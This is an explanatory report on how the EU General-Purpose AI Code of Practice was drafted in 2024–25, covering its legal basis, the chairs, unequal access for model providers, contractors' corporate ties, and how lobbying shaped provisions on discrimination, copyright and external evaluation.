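# Taking part in drafting the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–25

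## What was the Code, and how was its drafting organised?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, and a thousand or more people from companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries commented on their drafts. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission (the EU's executive), chose the experts, ran the process and now enforces the rules that the Code explains. Critics say the companies facing regulation had too much influence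 on the text. Assessing that criticism requires knowing the Code's legal effect and who had the power to make which decisions during the drafting.

### The duties behind the Code

The duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market. Article 53 applies to all of them. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts open-source models from the first two duties unless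 they pose systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) lists the additional duties that Article 55 places on the few providers above that threshold. They must evaluate their models, partly through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

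The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not tell engineers how much testing is enough, which risks count as systemic, or what belongs in a copyright policy. According to heise online's *Code of Practice for generative AI models presented*, lawmakers thought such details did not belong in a statute because the models and their problems vary so much. The EU usually sets out technical detail in harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but none existed for these models. Article 56 therefore made the AI Office responsible for getting a code drawn up in the meantime.

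### A late addition to the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the politics, and a year later negotiators from the Parliament, the member states and the Commission were stuck on how strictly to regulate what were then called "foundation models". On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany argued for a framework that would foster innovation and competition in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at the start. A critic writing on Verfassungsblog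 (2023), a forum for constitutional law, saw the influence of the European model companies Aleph Alpha and Mistral behind the paper and objected that no outsider would check whether companies kept their promises.

The result was a mix of binding law and codes of practice. A compromise text that circulated among the member states in the Council of the European Union (2023) combined "very limited obligations" with codes of practice. The Next Web (2023) reported that, under the political deal of December 2023, providers of the most powerful models would face binding duties, which codes would put into operation. So the three governments got their code, but as an aid to complying with law that carries fines, not as a replacement for it. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had asked for codes in its opening position. The final talks left no public record, so the link between the three-country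 paper and Article 56 is an inference, but the timing and wording strongly support it.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard appears. A company that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities initially assume it obeys the law, but the Code gives no such presumption. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, acknowledges that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

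Signing the Code has practical benefits. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promised that enforcement for signatories would concentrate on whether they keep to it. The Commission also promised that for a year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. A provider that does not sign must build its own case from scratch, showing "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and can expect more questions.

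Refusing to take part in the drafting carried a different risk. If no code had been finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have set common rules binding on every provider. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to weigh them against rules that might be worse. Throughout the drafting, the Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, a power that still appears in the older wording of *Article 56* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since removed that power and changed who judges a code's adequacy. In 2025 that was the job of the AI Office together with the AI Board, where the 27 member states sit; now the Commission decides after taking the Board's opinion into account.

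### From the call to the final text

The AI Office first leaned towards drafting the Code in private and opened the process only after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the Office published a call for participants and a public consultation. Applications closed on 25 August. The consultation ran until 18 September and drew 427 submissions, which became the basis for the first draft.

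The plenary, which included all admitted participants, first met online on 30 September and did its work in four working groups. Drafting then proceeded in rounds. In each round, the chairs (the usual name for all thirteen experts, including the vice-chairs) published a draft, took questions and comments in working-group meetings, collected written feedback, met the model providers in separate workshops, reported to the member states and the European Parliament, and redrafted.

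The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the kick-off. The groups discussed it the following week, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on it, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025. The chairs had planned a third for the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March, and participants could comment until 30 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described this as the last drafting round, with a final version due in May.

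The drafters missed the Act's 2 May 2025 deadline for the Code by more than two months, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July. On 1 August, the day before the duties covered by the Code began to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board published assessments that found it adequate. The assessments mattered because the Commission accepts adherence to a code as a way of showing compliance only if the code has passed such an assessment.

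### The chairs and their powers

The AI Office announced the chairs on the day of the kick-off, in a notice that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (transparency), Alexander Peukert (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani (transparency), Céline Castets-Renard (copyright) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
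| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was the best known of them. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. The two copyright drafters were law professors, and most of the others came from computer science or AI governance. Eight of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and Montréal.

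The division into four groups did not last. Group 1 held separate meetings on transparency and copyright from early on, and each topic became its own chapter, while groups 2, 3 and 4 combined their work in the safety and security chapter. The AI Office had also planned to name one chair to keep the whole text coherent, but it never did, and the chapters read like the work of separate teams.

The chairs wrote all three drafts and the final text, and their names are on the chapters, although the European AI Office described their main task as synthesising other people's submissions and moderating discussion. Article 56 mentions independent experts only among those who "may support the process". The chairs' role was unusual compared with that of a committee convenor in a European standards body, who also prepares drafts but has to bring the members to consensus. The AI Office urged participants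 in the Code to look for common ground, but no rule gave them a vote or a veto. The chairs could therefore include measures that most participants opposed, and they sometimes did.

The chairs could not, however, give the text legal effect on their own. The AI Office and the AI Board had to judge it adequate, and providers had to be willing to sign it. If the chairs had ignored the Commission or the large model companies altogether, even a good text would have had no effect. The absence of a consensus rule is therefore weaker evidence of the chairs' independence than it first seems, because providers could refuse to sign as well as argue, while participants whose consent was not needed at the end could only argue.

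### What the AI Office kept for itself

The AI Office wrote the consultation questions, selected the chairs, admitted the participants, set the calendar, published the drafts and gave the chairs legal advice. It also kept two important texts outside the chairs' control.

The AI Office, rather than the chairs, drew up the template for the public summary of training data. The chairs might have expected to write it, because Article 56 lists the level of detail in that summary among the matters for codes of practice to cover. The AI Office showed participants its preliminary ideas and took written comments until 31 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. As a result, a provider must fill in the template whether or not it signs the Code. The template was one of the documents that mattered most to authors and publishers who wanted to know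 whether a company had trained on their works.

The other text was a set of guidelines on scope. They set out when a model counts as general-purpose, when it poses systemic risk, and who its provider is if another firm modifies it. Those definitions determine which companies have duties. The AI Office consulted the public on the guidelines in April and May 2025, and the Commission issued them on 18 July, eight days after the Code.

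### Who could take part, and how many did

Admission depended on what kind of participant one was. Every organisation had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of groups that seek to influence its institutions. Beyond that, the European AI Office set these conditions:

- Model providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Releasing a model elsewhere and taking real steps towards an EU establishment or legal representative would do.
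- Firms that build on others' models, and industry associations, had to meet a similar test and show a legitimate interest in the Code.
- Civil society and rightsholder organisations needed an actual presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and proof that they represented the group they spoke for.
- Academics and other independent experts had to document expertise in at least one working group's subject. They could live anywhere, and they took part as individuals, not for their employers.

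A foreign company could qualify to take part on the basis of its plans, but a foreign campaign group could not. A single publisher or small charity that represented nobody else was told to work through an umbrella body. Researchers outside Europe could join freely. Participants could join as many working groups as they liked. The AI Office has not made public whether it turned anyone away.

Official counts of participants differ. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put attendance at the kick-off at "nearly 1,000". On publication day, 10 July 2025, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credited "over 1,000 stakeholders", while the AI Office thanked "1400+" in a closing message to participants, which the picture-industry association CEPIC posted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.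 The Commission includes member-state officials in the higher figure, but that does not explain the gap, because its count of around 1,000 in December 2024 already included them, as well as outside observers. Most likely, the lower figures count the plenary at a given moment and the higher one counts everyone who took part over the year. This is a guess, because neither the 1,000 nor the 1,400 figure comes with a breakdown.

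Both totals also overstate how many people worked on the text. The first draft drew 354 written submissions from about 1,000 participants, so at least six in ten sent in nothing under their own name in that round, though some will have contributed to a joint reply from their organisation. The AI Office counted more than 1,600 responses over all three drafts.

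## Who had access to the drafters, and was it fair?

Model providers had more access to the chairs than anyone else. The AI Office planned this from the start, and the gap seems to have widened in the last weeks before publication. The AI Act provides a decent reason for holding separate meetings with providers, but not for leaving other participants without minutes or for showing providers a late draft that the others did not get.

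Much of what outsiders know about the meetings comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl. The two groups, which work against corporate influence on EU policy, interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and analysed confidential lobby papers from Meta, Google and Microsoft. The papers cover the changes the companies wanted in the text; the findings on access rest on the interviews and on a reported list of the organisations invited to provider workshops. All the participants quoted by name came from think tanks, campaign groups or authors' organisations, and the AI Office had not replied by publication, so this is mostly one side's account. However, the AI Office's own notices support it on several points.

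### The channels

| Channel | Open to | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | All participants | Filling in a form on each draft, within two to four weeks |
| Working-group meetings | All participants in that group | Sending in and up-voting questions, answering polls, applying for a speaking slot |
| Summary plenaries | All participants | Hearing a summary of the working-group discussions |
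| Provider workshops | Model providers | Discussing the Code directly with the chairs, in at least four rounds |
| Civil society workshop | Civil society organisations | The same, once, after the third draft |
| Private meetings | Anyone a chair agreed to meet | Talking to one chair |

Participants in the working-group meetings submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an audience-question tool, and voted on each other's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said the only way to respond to a speaker was with an emoji. A few people got speaking slots, but the deadline for requesting one could fall before the AI Office had shared the document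 under discussion.

The European Commission described the same kind of meeting more favourably, as a chance to give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer their polls. Both descriptions can be accurate, because ten questions and a handful of speakers do count as verbal feedback, even though any one participant had little chance of being heard. Voting also favours questions that many people share over specialist questions that only one person would think to ask.

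The provider workshops were discussions with the chairs. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would ask the companies guiding questions, for instance about their answers to the public consultation. The discussion would be under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Providers could therefore discuss the Code with its drafters before there was a text, when everyone else had only the written consultation and the kick-off plenary.

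The reported invitation list for the workshops included fifteen US companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They made up nearly half the list, so it must have had a little over thirty names, including European developers such as Mistral. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. In March 2025, when the third draft came out, the European Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite them, and firms that build on others' models, to extra sessions. Van der Geest said that by the time of the civil society workshop, the organisers were telling participants that only minor changes were possible. Providers, by contrast, had a workshop in every round, including rounds when the structure of the Code was still open.

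### The case for treating providers differently

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that there had been no "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the European AI Office's July 2024 call, which offered providers dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

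A better defence begins with Article 56(3), under which the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other interested parties may "support the process". Only providers can sign the Code, and they have to carry it out. They know which tests are feasible and how much those tests cost, so the chairs would have been foolish not to ask them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office let in civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access.

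Companies, for their part, complained that the other participants outnumbered them. Google raised this in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on a tech-industry policy blog, put model developers at 4 percent of participants. That would be about 40 of 1,000, which roughly fits the length of the workshop list. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, estimated that industry as a whole, including firms that only use others' models, made up about 20 percent. She warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy and that companies could decline to use it.

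The plenary was not a voting body, so the head count mattered less than it would have in one. Being outnumbered probably hurt companies on Slido, where votes decided which questions came up, but they could also ask questions in their own workshops. Caroli's warning is more serious, but it rests on the companies' power not to sign, which they kept no matter how many other people joined the plenary.

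In the call for participants, the AI Office promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with everyone in the plenary. It repeated the promise in October 2024, and in December the European Commission wrote that minutes had been taken and "will be shared". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory in spring 2025 that participants had not received them. The Commission's files hold minutes of five workshops. For its next code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission put minutes of working-group meetings and a participant list online, so it can evidently publish such records.

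The minutes mattered because separate meetings are much easier to defend if outsiders can respond to what was said in them. For example, if a company told the chairs that an external safety evaluation would take six months, an academic who ran such evaluations could have disputed the claim, but only if they knew about it. High-level minutes without names would have made this possible while keeping to the Chatham House rule.

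### Short deadlines and small staffs

The AI Office had promised participants two weeks to comment on each draft, and it gave them at least two calendar weeks each time. Comments on the first draft were due by noon on 28 November, two weeks after it came out, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Disruptive Competition Project complained of "only 10 days", which is correct in working days. Participants had 27 days for the second draft, but that period included Christmas and New Year, and the text had grown from 36 pages to 66. They had 19 days for the third.

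The order of events in January 2025 made the second round worse than the 27 days suggest. Written comments were due on Wednesday 15 January. The AI Office had scheduled the governance working group's meeting for Thursday and the copyright group's for Friday, so participants in those groups had to comment before they could hear the chairs explain the draft. The provider workshops followed in the week of 20 January, so companies spoke to the chairs after everyone else had finished and could already know what other participants had raised in the meetings.

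Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had not explained the third draft's delay and that the text arrived in their mailboxes without notice. The European Writers' Council, which represents authors' associations, called the procedure rushed and "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge.

Industry disliked the pace as much as the campaign groups did, and the main cause was the Act's own deadline. But the same deadline was easier for a large organisation to handle. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow all four working groups, on top of other work. An anonymous source at an AI governance non-profit said that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined. Nobody has published a count, so this is only an impression, though a plausible one. A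 fair remedy would have been more time or earlier notice of dates, since longer plenary sessions would not have helped a group with one employee.

### The contractors who handled the comments

Written comments were the only channel open to everyone on equal terms, so it matters who read them. The chairs had three weeks between the comment deadline for the first draft and the publication of the second to get through 354 submissions, or about 17 a day. To help them, the AI Office had hired a consortium made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

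All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover, as Corporate Europe Observatory documented:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was already working on the Code. Wavestone also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
- Accenture bought Intellera in April 2024. Accenture describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
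- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and get a say in its research priorities.

According to insiders, the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications, prepared meetings by collecting questions and input, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. They did not write the Code itself. Most of this work is clerical, but summarising also takes some judgement, because it affects which objections look widespread and which look eccentric. Chairs with 17 submissions a day to read would have relied on the summaries. No one has presented a summary that distorted what participants wrote, but outsiders cannot check for distortion without the summaries.

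It is less clear than the campaign groups suggested whether the ties broke any rule. Under EU financial rules, the Commission must reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the job independently. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who has written on conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion here and that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. But Demmke said they could compromise the contractors and might be "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view", and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before publication. Wavestone cited its clients' privacy, and the other two did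 not respond.

In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that the complaint relied partly on the Commission's own tender documents, which barred bidders with conflicting interests that might harm the work. The Ombudsman had already found in 2020 that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before it gave the asset manager BlackRock a contract for a study on banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. In another case, about a study of merger policy, the Commission had itself ended a consultancy's contract because people might see the result as biased, and the European Ombudsman (2023) closed the case without further inquiry.

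The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint about the Code's contractors. In February 2026 she opened an inquiry that also concerns the Code, but it deals with data on energy use and was prompted by a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

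### One chair's private meetings

Outside the organised sessions, chairs could meet anyone who asked. Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the work on copyright, kept a public log of such meetings, and no other chair seems to have done the same. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries from November 2024 to June 2025.

| Who | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
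| Model developers | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
| Talks and lectures | 6 | Audiences in Athens, Berlin, Glasgow, Hamburg, Munich and Paris |
| Rightsholders | 5 | The German press agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, a music publishers' confederation, the scientific publishers' association STM |
| Academics | 4 | The European Copyright Society (twice), researchers from German institutions (twice) |
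| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Finland, Italy |
| Industry associations | 2 | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| NGOs and think tanks | 2 | Open Future Foundation, Lisbon Council |
| No name in the stored copy | 2 | Meetings on 16 January and 16 April 2025 |

Excluding talks, Peukert had 28 meetings. Model developers had 9 of these, about a third, or 11 if both unnamed entries were also developers. Rightsholders had 5. The categories are a little rough, since Adobe and Getty Images both sell stock pictures and offer image generators, but reclassifying either would not change the proportions much. Developers' share of the meetings was far larger than their 4 percent share of the plenary.

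Even so, the log suggests that more than one side got a hearing. A press agency got as many meetings as OpenAI, and copyright scholars came back for each of the first two drafts. Other groups were less well represented. Only one digital-rights group had a private meeting, and no authors' organisation did, although one of the talks was to Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors and performers.

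A list of meetings doesn't show who asked for one and was refused, who never thought to ask, how long each meeting lasted, or what changed in the draft because of it. Peukert's log also leaves out the Commission's own workshops, where providers met the chairs again. It covers the subject on which rightsholders were most active, so the chairs who wrote about systemic risk may have met a quite different mix of people. Those chairs' confidentiality declarations run until July 2030, so they are unlikely to fill in the details soon.

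### The last weeks before publication

The Commission published no draft between the third and the final text, but some people saw new versions. Peukert's log lists three meetings in late June about the "final version", all with governments. The last meeting it lists with a named model developer was on 19 May and concerned the third draft.

Companies were hearing more from the Commission. On 10 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*, for the news service MLex, that the Commission was holding bilateral talks to win the leading developers' support, although the developers were still uninformed about the copyright part. STM's *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*, an update for scientific publishers, gave the same account from the rightsholders' side. Two weeks later, model developers had received a revised draft of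 the systemic-risk rules, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that the Commission then invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a meeting on 2 July, where they would see the final version. This was probably the workshop that Kroet (2025) described in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, based on an internal document. The workshop's agenda included the "benefits of signing the Code".

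On 30 June, Paul Nemitz, who had just retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, publicly made the charge of favouritism. They wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a small number of leading US companies had enjoyed bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their opinion piece offers no documents for this, but the MLex reports support most of their account, except for its emphasis on a few American firms. Bertuzzi described the recipients as companies developing general-purpose models. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quoted a letter in which members of the European Parliament from several parties wrote that "most providers" had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted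 on significant changes. The divide seems to have been between providers and everybody else, with US companies the most prominent providers.

Article 56(3) is a weaker defence here than it is for the autumn workshops. In October the chairs needed to learn from companies how models are built and tested. In June the Commission wanted signatures, and it was showing companies a text that the public would see within weeks, so there were no trade secrets to protect. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission did not need to court the companies, because it could give the Code general validity without them, and that treating signatures as the measure of success invited companies to threaten not to sign. Meta had already said in February that it would not sign. Caroli, by contrast, thought a code without industry behind it would be an empty exercise, and the Commission evidently agreed. But even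 if it needed the signatures, it could have sent the same draft to all participants on the same day.

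## Whose demands reached the text, and has the text mattered?

Model providers got much of what they asked for. Between the second draft and the final text, the chairs removed discrimination from the list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess, and dropped checks on datasets obtained from third parties. But they kept outside evaluation of models before release, which providers had resisted, and tightened several copyright rules in the last round. The drafts are public, so the changes are easy to trace, but the reasons for them are harder to establish because the chairs seldom named the participants whose comments had persuaded them.

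### Large-scale, illegal discrimination

The first draft treated discrimination as a systemic risk if it was both "large-scale" and "illegal". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, objected to both words (CDT, 2024). It argued that "large-scale" could give discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, and that nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs kept both words. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) made discrimination one of five "selected systemic risks", alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human oversight. Signatories had to treat all five as systemic. Other risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance, went into a second list that signatories only had to consider.

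Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft then used identical wording, in confidential papers to the member states, to ask for discrimination to move to the optional list. The chairs made the change in the third draft, in March 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quoted the new list, which had "risk to non-discrimination" as one of a dozen optional examples.

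The sequence suggests influence, but the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a model can be biased without being advanced. The chairs had listed that criterion first among their considerations in the second draft, before the companies commented on that draft. They had also attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, rather than its capabilities. The safety chairs seem to have believed the argument, since they were still urging the Commission to limit enforcement to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities" in a July 2025 statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated or worked from a common draft, but not that the chairs acted on their request. The request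 probably matched the chairs' own reading of the law, and no outsider can say whether they would have made the change without the lobbying.

The final text gives back a little of what the third draft took away. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, name four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
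- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is not among them. However, signatories "will draw upon" a longer list of examples when they look for further systemic risks, and that list includes risks to non-discrimination. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but it need not assess the risk further if it concludes that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

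### Copyright checks on third-party datasets

Many developers train on text or images that somebody else has collected. Under the second draft, signatories acquiring such a dataset by agreement had to carry out "copyright due diligence". They had to ask the supplier for assurances about the copyright status of the contents and lawful access to them, and check whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, as they often would be for public datasets, signatories had to examine random samples, but not every work.

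Google and Microsoft complained in their lobby papers that the copyright measures would make them "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof". Three months later, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) asked for a much smaller check, "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawlers that had collected the data followed robots.txt. This is the file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

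Corporate Europe Observatory presented the dataset change as a retreat from due diligence to reasonable efforts. This is slightly inaccurate, because "reasonable efforts" was already in the heading of the December measure. The change weakened the measure by narrowing what signatories had to find out, from compliance with copyright law as a whole to one technical signal. The campaign group also wrongly suggested that the third draft had replaced the ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a softer promise. The draft kept the ban, except for open-source models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice*, more accurately described the dataset change as the removal of a requirement to verify copyright compliance.

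The final Code has no dataset check. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five copyright measures, one fewer than in the third draft. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the copyright chair told the last plenary session that he might drop the check because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, and had no reason to protect the companies on this point.

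The March change is the best evidence of company influence among the three provisions. It came soon after the companies' complaint and favoured them, and Peukert and Castets-Renard gave no legal reason for it, describing their section only as simpler and clearer. By the time the measure was deleted, it was so weak that rightsholders had little reason to defend it, which may be why nobody did. The companies still gained from the deletion, because a signatory can now train on a third party's dataset without making any check under the Code, although EU copyright law still applies to what it does with the contents.

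### Outside evaluation before release

Providers had less success in resisting outside testing of their models. The first draft called for them to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or other evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes this wording and notes that the AI Act does not provide for such audits.

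In a note to the second draft, the chairs described the resulting dispute in unusual detail. Providers said that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside tests might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could turn into a system of official approval before release. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted strict, mandatory testing. Under the chairs' compromise, a provider would need outside assessors if it could not show that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself.

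In March 2025 the chairs made outside assessment before release the general rule. The overview of commitments in their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) required it "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. So the draft demoted discrimination, but it also went against the companies on one of their main complaints.

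The rule survived, with two exceptions. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk unless one of these applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that is already on the market or has completed a full assessment. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, give rise to no materially different risk scenario, and have no known differences that would raise the risk.
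- The provider looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception will rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet, since such a model will usually beat the reference model on some benchmark. The second is looser because it depends on how hard a company looks for evaluators, and on a supply of them that the providers themselves had described as immature. Still, the chairs imposed a duty that many providers did not want, and the companies influenced the exceptions here more than the duty itself.

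### What else the drafters changed

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a provider's safety framework | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| Performance indicators | Proposed for many measures | None |
| Whistleblower protection | A separate commitment | No separate commitment |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "Best efforts" to comply | Full commitment, if the protocol is a recognised standard or is widely adopted and generally agreed |
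| Pirate websites | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known ones | Exclusion of sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
| Summary of the copyright policy | Commitment to publish | Encouragement to publish |
| Rightsholders' complaints | About unauthorised use of their works | About breaches of the copyright chapter |

Companies had reason to dislike the proposed six-monthly reviews of whether their safety framework, the document describing how they manage systemic risk, was still adequate. The final text made these reviews yearly. But it also requires an extra review whenever a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework is no longer adequate, while the December text only encouraged extra reviews after serious incidents.

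Under the second draft, providers would also document their training data much more fully, recording the names of their crawlers, the organisations that manage their data labellers, and the share of data from each kind of source. They would give most of this information to the authorities on request. The transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gathered the documentation into a single form, and the final Code keeps such a form. Firms that build products on the models gained less. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that providers would have to document how they looked for biases in their data but would not have to share this with those firms.

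Rightsholders and users' groups were on the same side over opt-outs, and they won. The copyright chair had insisted through several rounds that robots.txt was the only international standard and that the Code could ask for no more than best efforts on anything else. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders opposed this because robots.txt works badly for music or films that appear on other people's platforms. The chair gave way in the final text. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* suggests one reason: EU copyright law makes respect for opt-outs an absolute condition, so a company that only made its best efforts could have followed the Code and still broken the law.

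The rule on pirate sites is firmer than in the third draft, which required only "reasonable efforts". But it still covers only sites that a court or public authority has recognised as such. Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a comment by a Swedish rightsholders' group, had objected to that limit because court cases are slow and there are many pirate sites.

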